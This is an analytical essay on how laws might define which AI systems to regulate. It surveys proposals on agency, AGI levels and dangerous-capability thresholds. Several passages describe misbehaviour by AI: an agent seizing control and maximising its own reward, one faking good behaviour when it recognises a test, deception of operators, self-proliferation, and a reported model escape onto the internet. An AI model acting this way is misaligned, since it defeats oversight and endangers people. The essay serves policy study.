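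Specialists can also start from different ideas of what they are rating. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) scored four systems on four scales from 0 to 5, including autonomy and goal complexity. A Waymo driverless car got 4 on both, while ChatGPT-3.5 got 2 for autonomy and 3 for goal complexity. Matteucci and colleagues had placed Tesla's driving software below ChatGPT. Both teams could be right, because the two cars differ and a car can drive itself well without any notion of power. But a regulator who asked both teams whether a self-driving car or ChatGPT was more of an agent might get opposite answers. Consistent ratings would require a written rubric as well as a shared file of evidence.

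### A cheap screen before a costly test

Evaluating Property X would be intrusive and expensive, so Matteucci and colleagues want regulators to do it for only a few systems. Because the danger requires both high capability and high Property X, a regulator can look for capability first and leave most other systems alone. They suggest nine indicators:

- Compute: the computing power needed to train and run the system.
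- Load: its size, such as its number of parameters.
- Software: the algorithms and supporting programs.
- Physical components: data centres, laboratories, hardware and energy use.
- Time: how long training and running take.
- Human supervision: how far people take part in training or check the system's decisions.
- Data: how much the developers use, and of what type.
- Behaviour: how closely the system's actions match its operators' expectations.
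- Interpretability and explainability: how well people can understand how it works.

A regulator might notice that a company has bought an exceptional amount of computing power or is collecting personal data on a huge scale. It would then ask about the system's size, training and supervision. If the answers suggested high capability, specialists would test the system during development or after release. They would look for deception, strategic planning beyond the system's intended purpose and attempts to bypass safeguards, and score the results against a rubric. Above a certain score, the company would have to take further steps before continuing, such as keeping audit logs and having people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour.

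The Alignment Research Centre, an outside group, ran something like the costly test when it tested GPT-4 for power-seeking before OpenAI released the model in 2023. Matteucci and colleagues suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for enforcement. Its inspectors cannot check every reactor and spent fuel rod, so they rely on random samples and remote surveillance. An AI regulator could also interview staff, inspect buildings and listen to whistleblowers.

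The paper gives no thresholds or weights for the screen's nine indicators. It presents them all as signs of high capability, but poor supervision and unexpected behaviour are better described as signs of risk, since even a badly written spreadsheet can show both. The screen may also miss a system high in Property X if training it took little computing power. Matteucci and colleagues acknowledge that some research may produce sophisticated systems this way, and they say that an advanced system with little supervision should cause concern in any case. Applying that rule would catch some of the systems the screen misses, but it could also require the regulator to review many ordinary business agents.

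No reliable test of Property X exists. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose training probes, which are simple statistical detectors, on the numbers inside a language model as it works through multi-step tasks. The probes would estimate how rigidly the model keeps its preferences from task to task, how independently it operates, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. Each score would run from −1 to 1. Adjusting the same internal numbers could strengthen or weaken a trait while the model was running, and a regulator could set a maximum, with lower limits in sensitive industries.

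A deceptive agent might find it harder to disguise its internal state than its answers. But Boddy and Joseph have not yet shown that the method works. Their three traits also leave out strategic awareness, so even a successful version would measure only part of Property X.

### A ban on building long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) do not want safety to depend on such a test. Their *Science* article, *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, proposes that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

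A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Because the definition concerns design, a regulator could in principle apply it by examining the training method, without waiting to see what the system does. The definition does not specify how long the time horizon must be.

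The case for the ban starts from reinforcement learning. If developers tell an advanced system to maximise its reward and then sometimes withhold the reward, the system has an incentive to remove the people who control it. Cohen and colleagues think long-term planners more generally have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control.

Michael Cohen set out the assumptions behind an earlier version of this argument on the Center for AI Policy podcast in September 2024. He assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gathers information when doing so is worthwhile. He also assumes that it does not rule out in advance that tampering with its own reward signal would be worthwhile, that trying this would not have a large downside, and that the agent has some way of taking control. If all this is true, Cohen expects the agent to seize control,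 set its reward to the maximum and then guard against interruption. The chance of an interruption never falls to zero, so the agent could always use more energy to reduce it.

To find out whether a system would escape, testers would have to give it a real opportunity, which it might take. They could offer a fake one instead, but a system that recognised the trick would have good reason to behave well until its release. Cohen warned that such tricks could work for years, in hundreds of papers, and then fail with the first systems able to recognise them. This is a strong reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety. A failed test would still be informative, however, and tests may work well on systems that cannot yet recognise them. The warning also applies to the evaluation that Matteucci and colleagues propose, which would be least reliable for the most capable systems.

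Cohen conceded that the definition alone does not imply danger, and said that some long-term planners would be "not only benign but magnificent". The ban rests on the claim that nobody yet knows how to build a long-term planner that could overpower people but would not do so. Cohen would relax the rules as the science improved, and accepts that they would stop some harmless systems until then.

The words "sufficiently capable" are harder to turn into law. Cohen's concern is whether a system could escape human control and take over infrastructure, which testers cannot safely try out. Cohen therefore suggests listing warning capabilities and estimating the resources and training needed to produce them. The number of operations used in training is one possible proxy, though Cohen called it crude. The threshold discussed in the interview could be anywhere from "10 to the 20 something" to "10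 to the 30 something".

Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, on the grounds that even a perfect imitator would not try to do radically superhuman things. In 2024 Cohen considered chatbots a hybrid. Most of their strength came from imitating human text, but their developers had also trained them with rewards based on human feedback, which technically made them weak reinforcement learners. Rewarding a language model for finishing long tasks would weaken the case for exempting it. A regulator would have to decide how much of this training turns an imitator into a planner.

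### A limit on consecutive actions

Osogami (2025), a researcher at IBM, objects in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that training resources reveal too little about agents that gain much of their ability by reasoning while they run. Counting the computation agents use while running would not solve this, because an agent can store the results of one run and use them in another, so there is no clear place to start or stop counting. Osogami proposes counting actions instead and limiting how many an agent may take in a row without human involvement.

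The developer first lists the permitted actions, leaving out any that could be catastrophic alone, such as launching a nuclear weapon. People then gather evidence about short sequences of the remaining actions. If experience shows that every sequence of up to 1,000 actions carries very low risk, the agent may take 1,001 before someone checks its work. Similar results at that length could justify another increase. Osogami expects and intends this process to slow the spread of autonomous agents.

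Let g(z) be the unknown danger of a sequence z, where z is acceptable if g(z) ≤ 0. Assume that the danger of two sequences differs by at most the distance d between them, so that |g(z) − g(z₀)| ≤ d(z, z₀). If a sequence z₀ is safe by a margin ε, meaning that g(z₀) ≤ −ε, then any sequence z within a distance ε of z₀ has g(z) ≤ −ε + ε = 0 and is also acceptable. In the simplest version of the rule, the distance is the difference in length and the margin is one action.

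This version of the formula treats two sequences of the same length as equally dangerous because the distance between them is zero, even if one consists of a thousand web searches and the other of a thousand bank transfers. Osogami acknowledges that length does not measure risk directly, and argues only that a higher limit leaves room for more dangerous sequences. Comparing the actions themselves would be more accurate but harder to write into a general rule.

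Developers or the companies using the agents would send the regulator the list of permitted actions, the proposed limit on the number of actions, an explanation of how they count them, and the evidence that sequences below the limit are safe. Different types of agent would have different limits. The agent could count its own actions and stop at the limit, and the law would punish companies that evaded the rule. When several agents work together, the limit would apply to their combined actions. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate without any arrangement.

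Applicants define what counts as an action, so they may choose large units. For example, they could count one typed command as a single action even if it starts a program that sends ten thousand emails. Osogami partly addresses this by treating an agent as not ready for use if its range of actions is so open-ended that nobody can make sure each one is safe. Taken strictly, this rule would exclude most agents that can type any command.

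The safety evidence also has a weakness. Osogami warns that an agent may behave well only when it recognises a test, or only until a set date. Such an agent could build up a perfect record on short sequences. The limit would still restrict what it could do between checks, provided the checkers understood what they saw.

### One coding agent under the three rules

In an invented example, a small company adds a scaffold to a leading developer's language model so that it can maintain a hospital's appointment software. The developer trained the model with a very large amount of computing power and rewarded it for completing long programming tasks. Each night the agent reads fault reports, edits the code, tests it and installs the new version. It takes about 400 actions before anyone looks at the result. The regulator's rule on consecutive actions sets a limit of 100 for agents of this type.

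| Proposal | Would it catch the agent? | At what stage? | On what evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matteucci and colleagues | It would probably have to undergo testing; restrictions would depend on its score | During development or after release | Computing power, supervision and other indicators, then test results |
| Cohen and colleagues | Yes, if its goals count as long-term and the model is over the capability limit | Before the developer builds the model | Training method and planned resources |
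| Osogami | Yes, it would have to stop for a check after every 100 actions | Before the company puts it to use, and while it runs | Permitted actions, their number, and the record of shorter runs |

All three rules could burden an agent even if the worst it ever does is break a booking page. They also fall on different parties. The ban applies to the developer and, if it worked, would leave the small company with no such model to buy. The limit on actions applies mainly to the company, which chose to let the agent work through the night. The screen could involve both, because the developer supplied the computing power and the company removed the supervision.

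The results change with the details. If the company used a small, cheap model and let it take 5,000 actions, the ban would probably not apply, and the screen might miss the agent unless the lack of supervision drew attention. The limit would still stop it after 100 actions. If the company instead removed the scaffold and had its programmers paste code into a chat window, a person would see every answer, and almost no actions would count toward the limit. The ban would still apply, because the developer would already have built the planner.

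## Is matching or exceeding human ability the right test?

A regulator could ask how a system compares with people, instead of how it plans or how many actions it takes. This comparison is the idea behind AGI, and some researchers treat the arrival of AGI as the point where extreme risks begin. Some bills use it too. Someone has to specify which people and which tasks to compare, so the test is harder to apply than it sounds, even though everyone knows roughly what people can do.

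### A grid of performance and generality

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) replaced the single threshold for AGI with a grid of performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. A narrow system does one or a few clearly defined tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

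| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online services where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
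| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

From Level 2 upwards, a system is compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate people. A general system reaches a level by meeting that level's standard on most tasks, and it may do much better on a few. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level but performed most tasks, including mathematics, at the Emerging level, so they put it at Level 1.

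The grid classifies systems by what they can do, not how they do it, so an AGI need not be conscious or think like a person. It also need not be in use. If AGI meant a system that had replaced a certain share of workers, whether a system qualified would depend on labour law and public opinion as well as the technology.

A law could use the levels to tighten its requirements gradually. Morris and colleagues expect the risks at the lower levels to come mostly from how people use the systems. They associate Expert AGI with mass job losses, and Exceptional AGI and superintelligence with systems that might deceive their operators. They also warn that the order in which a system gains skills matters, since one that masters chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be dangerous. This is a problem for their own grid, because two systems at the same level may have very different skills.

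### Why the grid leaves out autonomy

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale with six levels, according to how people and AI share the work. At the lowest level, a person does everything. The AI is then, in ascending order, a tool (such as a grammar checker), a consultant that summarises documents on request, an equal collaborator, an expert that leads the work while a person guides it, and an agent that acts alone.

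They separate the scales because capability makes a way of using a system possible, but designers and users decide whether to adopt it. Even when self-driving cars work perfectly, driving examiners will need cars that candidates can drive themselves. A company could likewise build an AGI and use it only as a consultant. The risk depends partly on that choice, so it can't be judged from a capability rating alone. For example, the firm with the late-paying customers could have a model draft letters or have it collect debts by itself, and the model would have the same place on the grid either way.

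Their forecast of how the two scales would line up now looks doubtful. They thought fully autonomous personal assistants would probably require Exceptional AGI. But when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its demonstration video showed the model formatting a contract and building a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

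Morris and colleagues could reply that such agents have not reached the top of the autonomy scale. They assume in their definition that a fully autonomous AI does what people want without constant oversight and consults them when appropriate. That reply would defend the forecast, but it would leave no clear place on the scale for an agent that acts alone and behaves badly. Morris and colleagues also list misalignment among the risks of full autonomy, which fits poorly with their assumption.

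### Danger where three properties meet

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) makes autonomy part of the definition. Aguirre objects to the phrase "human-level" because people differ so much at any kind of mental work that there is no single human level, and because intelligence has many dimensions, so an AI that matched people on some would be far above or below them on others. Aguirre instead reads the letters AGI as autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). In Aguirre's view, the most acute risks come from systems that are strong in all three, a combination that only humans had in early 2025.

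Aguirre's test resembles the chart by Matteucci and colleagues, in which a system is dangerous only if it is high in both capability and Property X. Aguirre splits capability into two parts and replaces Property X with autonomy. This makes the test easier to apply but leaves out strategic awareness, so a system could be strong in both parts of capability and in autonomy without understanding what it could gain from power.

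Aguirre derives five tiers of oversight from the test. Several depend on a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; may include a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Developer registers with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
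| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Authority approves a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on major harm, plus features such as a permanent off switch |
| RT-4 | Over a cap on computing | Prohibited until countries agree to raise the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to raise the cap |

Because new regulation takes years, Aguirre would start by changing who pays for harm. Companies that build or run systems strong in all three properties would be liable even if they had not been careless, and an injured person could claim from any company involved. Ordinary liability, which requires fault, would apply if the developer showed that its system was weak, narrow or passive. This would give companies a financial reason to leave out at least one of the properties.

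### An adviser with two of the three

Suppose a company trains a language model that answers questions about medicine, law and engineering as well as specialists do. It cannot browse the web or run programs, and it stops after each answer. The model is strong in generality and intelligence but apparently not in autonomy, so it falls in RT-2. Its developer must register before training and then obtain approval for a safety case and independent audits. If a wrong answer injured someone, the victim would have to show that the company was at fault.

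A customer then adds a scaffold with an email account and a command line, and the adviser starts negotiating contracts and ordering parts. It is now strong in all three and belongs in RT-3. But it has already been trained, so the developer can no longer get its plan approved before training.

Aguirre's wording partly deals with this. Autonomy counts as strong if people can easily make a system carry out tasks with many steps, and a passive system must stay limited even after modest changes. If an ordinary scaffold is enough to make the adviser carry out such tasks, the adviser was in RT-3 from the start. This closes the loophole, but it also means that few expert general models would qualify as passive. The exceptions might be models trained to plan badly or to avoid questions about taking action, both of which Aguirre suggests. Aguirre also concedes that greatly increasing one of the properties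 tends to increase the others.

The same tier includes MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which is much less worrying. Aguirre lists it as strong in both generality and intelligence, but treats its close relative AlphaGo as narrow. DeepMind would therefore need an approved safety case before releasing a program known mainly for winning games. Counting strong properties does not distinguish MuZero from the expert adviser, although only the adviser has information about poisons or power grids.

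### A score based on human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a more exact human standard, defining an AGI as a system that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on human ability tests. The list excludes physical skills. Each of ten domains contributes up to 10 points, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI.

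| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out who knows whom from a few clues | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
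| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain divides into narrower abilities with their own points. In reasoning, for instance, deduction is worth 2 points, induction 4, understanding other people's beliefs 2, planning 1, and working out a hidden rule from feedback 1. GPT-5 scored 7 of these 10 points, losing two for induction and the one for hidden rules.

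Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. Graders can therefore use the best tests available at the time, and a developer cannot earn the points just by training its model on known answers. But graders have to use judgement, so two of them may give the same system different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5. More than a year later, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its figures from their table of scores.

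The total is an ordinary average. With each domain rescaled to run from 0 to 100, GPT-5's score is (90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) ÷ 10 = 57. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that this lets excellence in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten numbers and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a score of 0 because its memory score is 0. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent at all.

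Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which is hard to reconcile with a plain average. They warn that a system without long-term memory would be badly impaired even if it scored 90 points, and they recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains alongside the total.

The score is even less suitable as a measure of danger. Planning, which is central to Carlsmith's definition of an APS system, is worth 1 point out of 100, and GPT-5 already gets that point. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, praises the AGI definition behind the score for specifying exactly whom machines are compared with, but notes that it excludes autonomous agency and leaves unclear whether performance in response to prompts is enough.

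Developers make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it a very long text to work from or a way to search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality. Their complaint is reasonable if the aim is to compare minds, but a regulator should want to know what an agent can do with its notes and search tools, since it will have them when it acts. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an AI able to engineer a pandemic or attack a power grid could arrive before AGI, and they do not present AGI as the threshold of danger.

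### Which people, and which tasks?

The definitions share the idea of a human yardstick but compare AI with different people on different work.

| Definition | Which people? | Which tasks? | How many of them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | The median adult with the relevant skill | Non-physical tasks, including learning | Most |
| Aguirre, full AGI | Top experts | Intellectual tasks | Roughly all |
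| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten domains of mental ability | All, for a score of 100 |
| OpenAI's 2018 charter | Humans, not further specified | Economically valuable work | Most |

A program might read chest X-rays better than almost any member of the public but worse than a typical radiologist. It would outperform the well-educated adult but not the median skilled adult. Aguirre's full AGI would have to match the best radiologists as well as the best lawyers and engineers, and Aguirre notes that no human has that range.

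It is also unclear whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI. Morris and colleagues leave the question open, though for self-driving cars they lean towards allowing tools, because the realistic alternative is a driver with modern safety aids. If every comparison allowed AI tools, the human standard would rise each time those tools improved, and an unchanged system could drop a level.

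The phrase "most tasks" causes more trouble. Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks to include, what share of them a system must pass, or which tasks, if any, it must always pass. They think a complete list is impossible and want a test that people keep adding tasks to. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since no single person can do everything either.

This may be good enough for science, but it gives companies an easy way to stay outside a regulated class. As Morris and colleagues explain, showing that a system is not an AGI at a given level only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. A developer would look hard for such tasks, and could also create them by leaving out abilities. If a law required 100 points on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, leaving out hearing would keep a model exempt forever, however good it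 became at everything else. A lower threshold would make this harder, but someone would have to justify the number.

### Far above people and far below them

Uneven ability matters for this test because the gaps are very large in late 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that in November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that humans had failed to solve since the late 1970s.

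The Remote Labor Index tests more ordinary work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 met that standard on 41.3% of projects and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on about 21%. The proofs may have come from different models, so the comparison is between each company's best results. Even so, companies whose AI had solved a famous problem were selling models that did not match a human professional on most of the projects.

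The gaps are also narrowing quickly. Scores on the *Remote Labor Index* have risen since Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, when the best agent completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects to a professional standard. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to discover how unfamiliar environments work, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By August 2026 the best score was 30.16%, from Claude Opus 5, according to Green Flag Digital's *Top AI Models and LLM Leaderboards* (2026). The leading model scored 92.5% on the older ARC-AGI-2 test.

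When abilities are this uneven, there is no single moment when AI reaches the human level. A rule that applies only once a system is competent at most tasks may come into force long after the system has become superhuman at something dangerous, but one that takes effect at the first superhuman skill would have covered chess programs decades ago. Carlsmith's test of advanced capability handles unevenness better, because a system can meet it through hacking alone, even if it is poor at freelance design work.

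### "AGI" and "Super Intelligence" in use

Companies and governments use terms like AGI before researchers agree on what they mean. At the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Fried reports that Brockman said of AGI's arrival that "it might be about this model" but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) presented the same briefing as a plain claim that Astra did qualify.

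OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra's result of about 21% on freelance projects suggests that it falls short of that standard, although such projects are only a small part of the economy. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a different standard that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. They object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also make billions.

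A company may gain publicity by announcing AGI, but it would have an incentive to avoid the label if it brought legal duties. OpenAI restricted Astra's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers because the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, not because of the AGI label.

The United States government has stretched "superintelligence" much further. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) adds that the order defines the new term by referring to that definition. The order also gave the president's science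 adviser until 28 November to propose a law with its own definition.

*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in early December Trump called "super" a much more accurate word than "artificial", while some agencies were still writing "AI". As the order uses the term, Super Intelligence includes a federal office's spam filter. Morris and colleagues use "superintelligence" to mean a general system that outperforms every human, and they knew of none. A statute that restricted "superintelligence" without defining it could therefore be read to cover the spam filter or to cover no existing system.

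## Could the class be a list of dangerous abilities?

A law can avoid terms like AGI by naming the abilities that worry its drafters, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. Nobody then has to decide whether a system plans, understands power or matches a well-educated adult. Two papers from 2023 set out this approach. The leading AI companies have since based rules for themselves on lists of dangerous capabilities, meaning specific abilities that could enable severe harm.

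### The 2023 definition of frontier AI

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models whose abilities could pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models, such as large language models, on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. The paper gives four examples of abilities dangerous enough to qualify: letting a non-expert design and make new chemical or biological weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, hacking on a catastrophic scale, and evading human control through deception.

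The definition covers models that "could" have such abilities because many of the proposed rules apply before anyone knows what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues did not think any model then in use was dangerous enough to qualify, but they advised regulators to assume the next generation might be. As a first filter, they suggested looking at models trained with unusually large amounts of computing power.

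Specialised programs fall outside the definition, however dangerous they are. Researchers once set a drug-discovery program to find the most toxic molecules it could, and it proposed more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues would leave such programs to other laws. Someone who builds a narrow tool for finding poisons knows what it is for, so they are easier to hold liable.

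They gave three reasons why rules for particular uses of AI, such as policing, would not be enough. The first is that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with size, but some skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, have seemed to appear suddenly. Researchers dispute this interpretation. Users also discover abilities after release, as when they found that models solved problems better if told to reason step by step.

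The second reason is that safeguards on a released model can fail. An email assistant might obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in an incoming message. The third is that models spread quickly. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, people posted copies on several websites within a week. A developer could therefore release a dangerous ability without knowing it, and criminals could have it before a regulator noticed. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation should begin while a model is in development. They admitted that their definition was not precise enough for a law, and did not say what should count as "sufficiently dangerous".

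### Nine abilities to test for

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) offers testers a longer list. It concerns harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable damage to the social and political order.

| Capability | What a model might be able to do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit flaws in software while avoiding detection |
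| Deception | Tell believable lies and keep track of what it has to hide |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Talk people into things they would not otherwise do |
| Political strategy | Plan how someone could gain influence among many rivals |
| Weapons acquisition | Give usable instructions for making a biological weapon |
| Long-horizon planning | Carry out long plans in unfamiliar settings and adapt to obstacles |
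| AI development | Build new AI systems, or make the people who build them much more productive |
| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, in a test or in real use |
| Self-proliferation | Escape, earn money and rent computers to run more AI systems |

A text generator could have several of these abilities, including the one for weapons, so the list covers systems that definitions based on agency leave out. But the list also includes long-horizon planning, which is close to part of Carlsmith's definition of an APS system. Situational awareness differs from Carlsmith's strategic awareness, since a model could detect that it was in a test without being able to work out what it could gain from power.

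Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. Under this rule, capability alone puts a model in the class. Propensity matters afterwards, because a developer who wanted to release the model would need strong evidence that it behaves as intended.

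The rule still requires a judgement about which abilities would be enough. Shevlane and colleagues expect the worst cases to combine several of them, but leave finding the most dangerous combinations to later research. They also point out that a user or a hired worker can supply an ability that the model lacks. A model that could design a weapon but not build one might still be dangerous if its user had a laboratory.

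### How much of an ability is too much?

A chemistry textbook gives some help to a person who wants to make a weapon, so a list also needs thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares four types of threshold in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

| Type | What it specifies | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | An amount of computing used in training | Easy to measure | Misses small dangerous models and catches large harmless ones |
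| Risk | An acceptable likelihood and size of harm | Most directly linked to effects on society | Nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably |
| Capability | An ability that would be unacceptable without safeguards | Closer to the harm than compute, and easier to measure than risk | Can miss how people will use the system |
| Outcome | A harm to prevent, with scenarios that lead to it | The scenarios stay relevant as models change | Testers must judge whether the model uniquely enables a scenario |

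Aviation regulators use risk thresholds, such as a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can set these because they have records of past flights and understand how aircraft fail, but AI developers have no comparable record. The Frontier Model Forum considers capability thresholds an effective compromise and found that they were the most common type of threshold in companies' safety frameworks.

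### Three company thresholds

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind apply the same idea quite differently in their thresholds.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A system crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a system has crossed this threshold, so the company has to weigh the evidence and argue its case. For models that cross it, Anthropic promises to filter dangerous requests, exempt only trusted users from the filters, pay outsiders to look for ways around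 them, and protect the models from theft.

In February 2026, Anthropic changed what it commits to do at its thresholds. It had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second part on its own. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. But a threshold that leads to safeguards and published reports is less of a barrier than one that leads to a pause.

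OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

A dispute in July 2026 showed that the Critical level for cybersecurity was unclear. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that an OpenAI model had exploited an unknown flaw in the company's code, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Wildeford argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another person suggested to Fortune that the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

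OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical abilities in a model after GPT-5.6 Sol. This standard requires less evidence than showing that a model has those abilities. It will include some models that are less dangerous than they seem, but the company does not have to wait for proof.

Google DeepMind uses the term "critical capability levels" for levels of ability that call for its strictest governance and safeguards. In September 2025 it added one for harmful manipulation, which SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) describes as the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour at scale in high-stakes situations. The company starts with early-warning tests, then assesses the model's capabilities and risks more broadly, and finally decides whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025).

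In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in certain areas and merged its misalignment and AI research categories. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

OpenAI, by contrast, had dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, on the grounds that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. An unusually persuasive model could therefore reach a risk threshold at Google DeepMind but not under OpenAI's main framework. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing, since the earlier version had described a Critical model as one that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief.

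### The four risks in the European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a common list of four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-offence; and harmful manipulation. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices align with the code and with California law. The framework has risk tiers for all four risks, so OpenAI now assesses manipulation for legal purposes even though it had dropped persuasion from its own list.

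The list of four risks is narrower than Shevlane and colleagues' list of nine abilities. Weapons, hacking and manipulation appear on both. Political strategy, AI development, long-horizon planning, situational awareness and self-proliferation are not listed separately among the four risks. The last three matter mainly because they could contribute to a loss of control.

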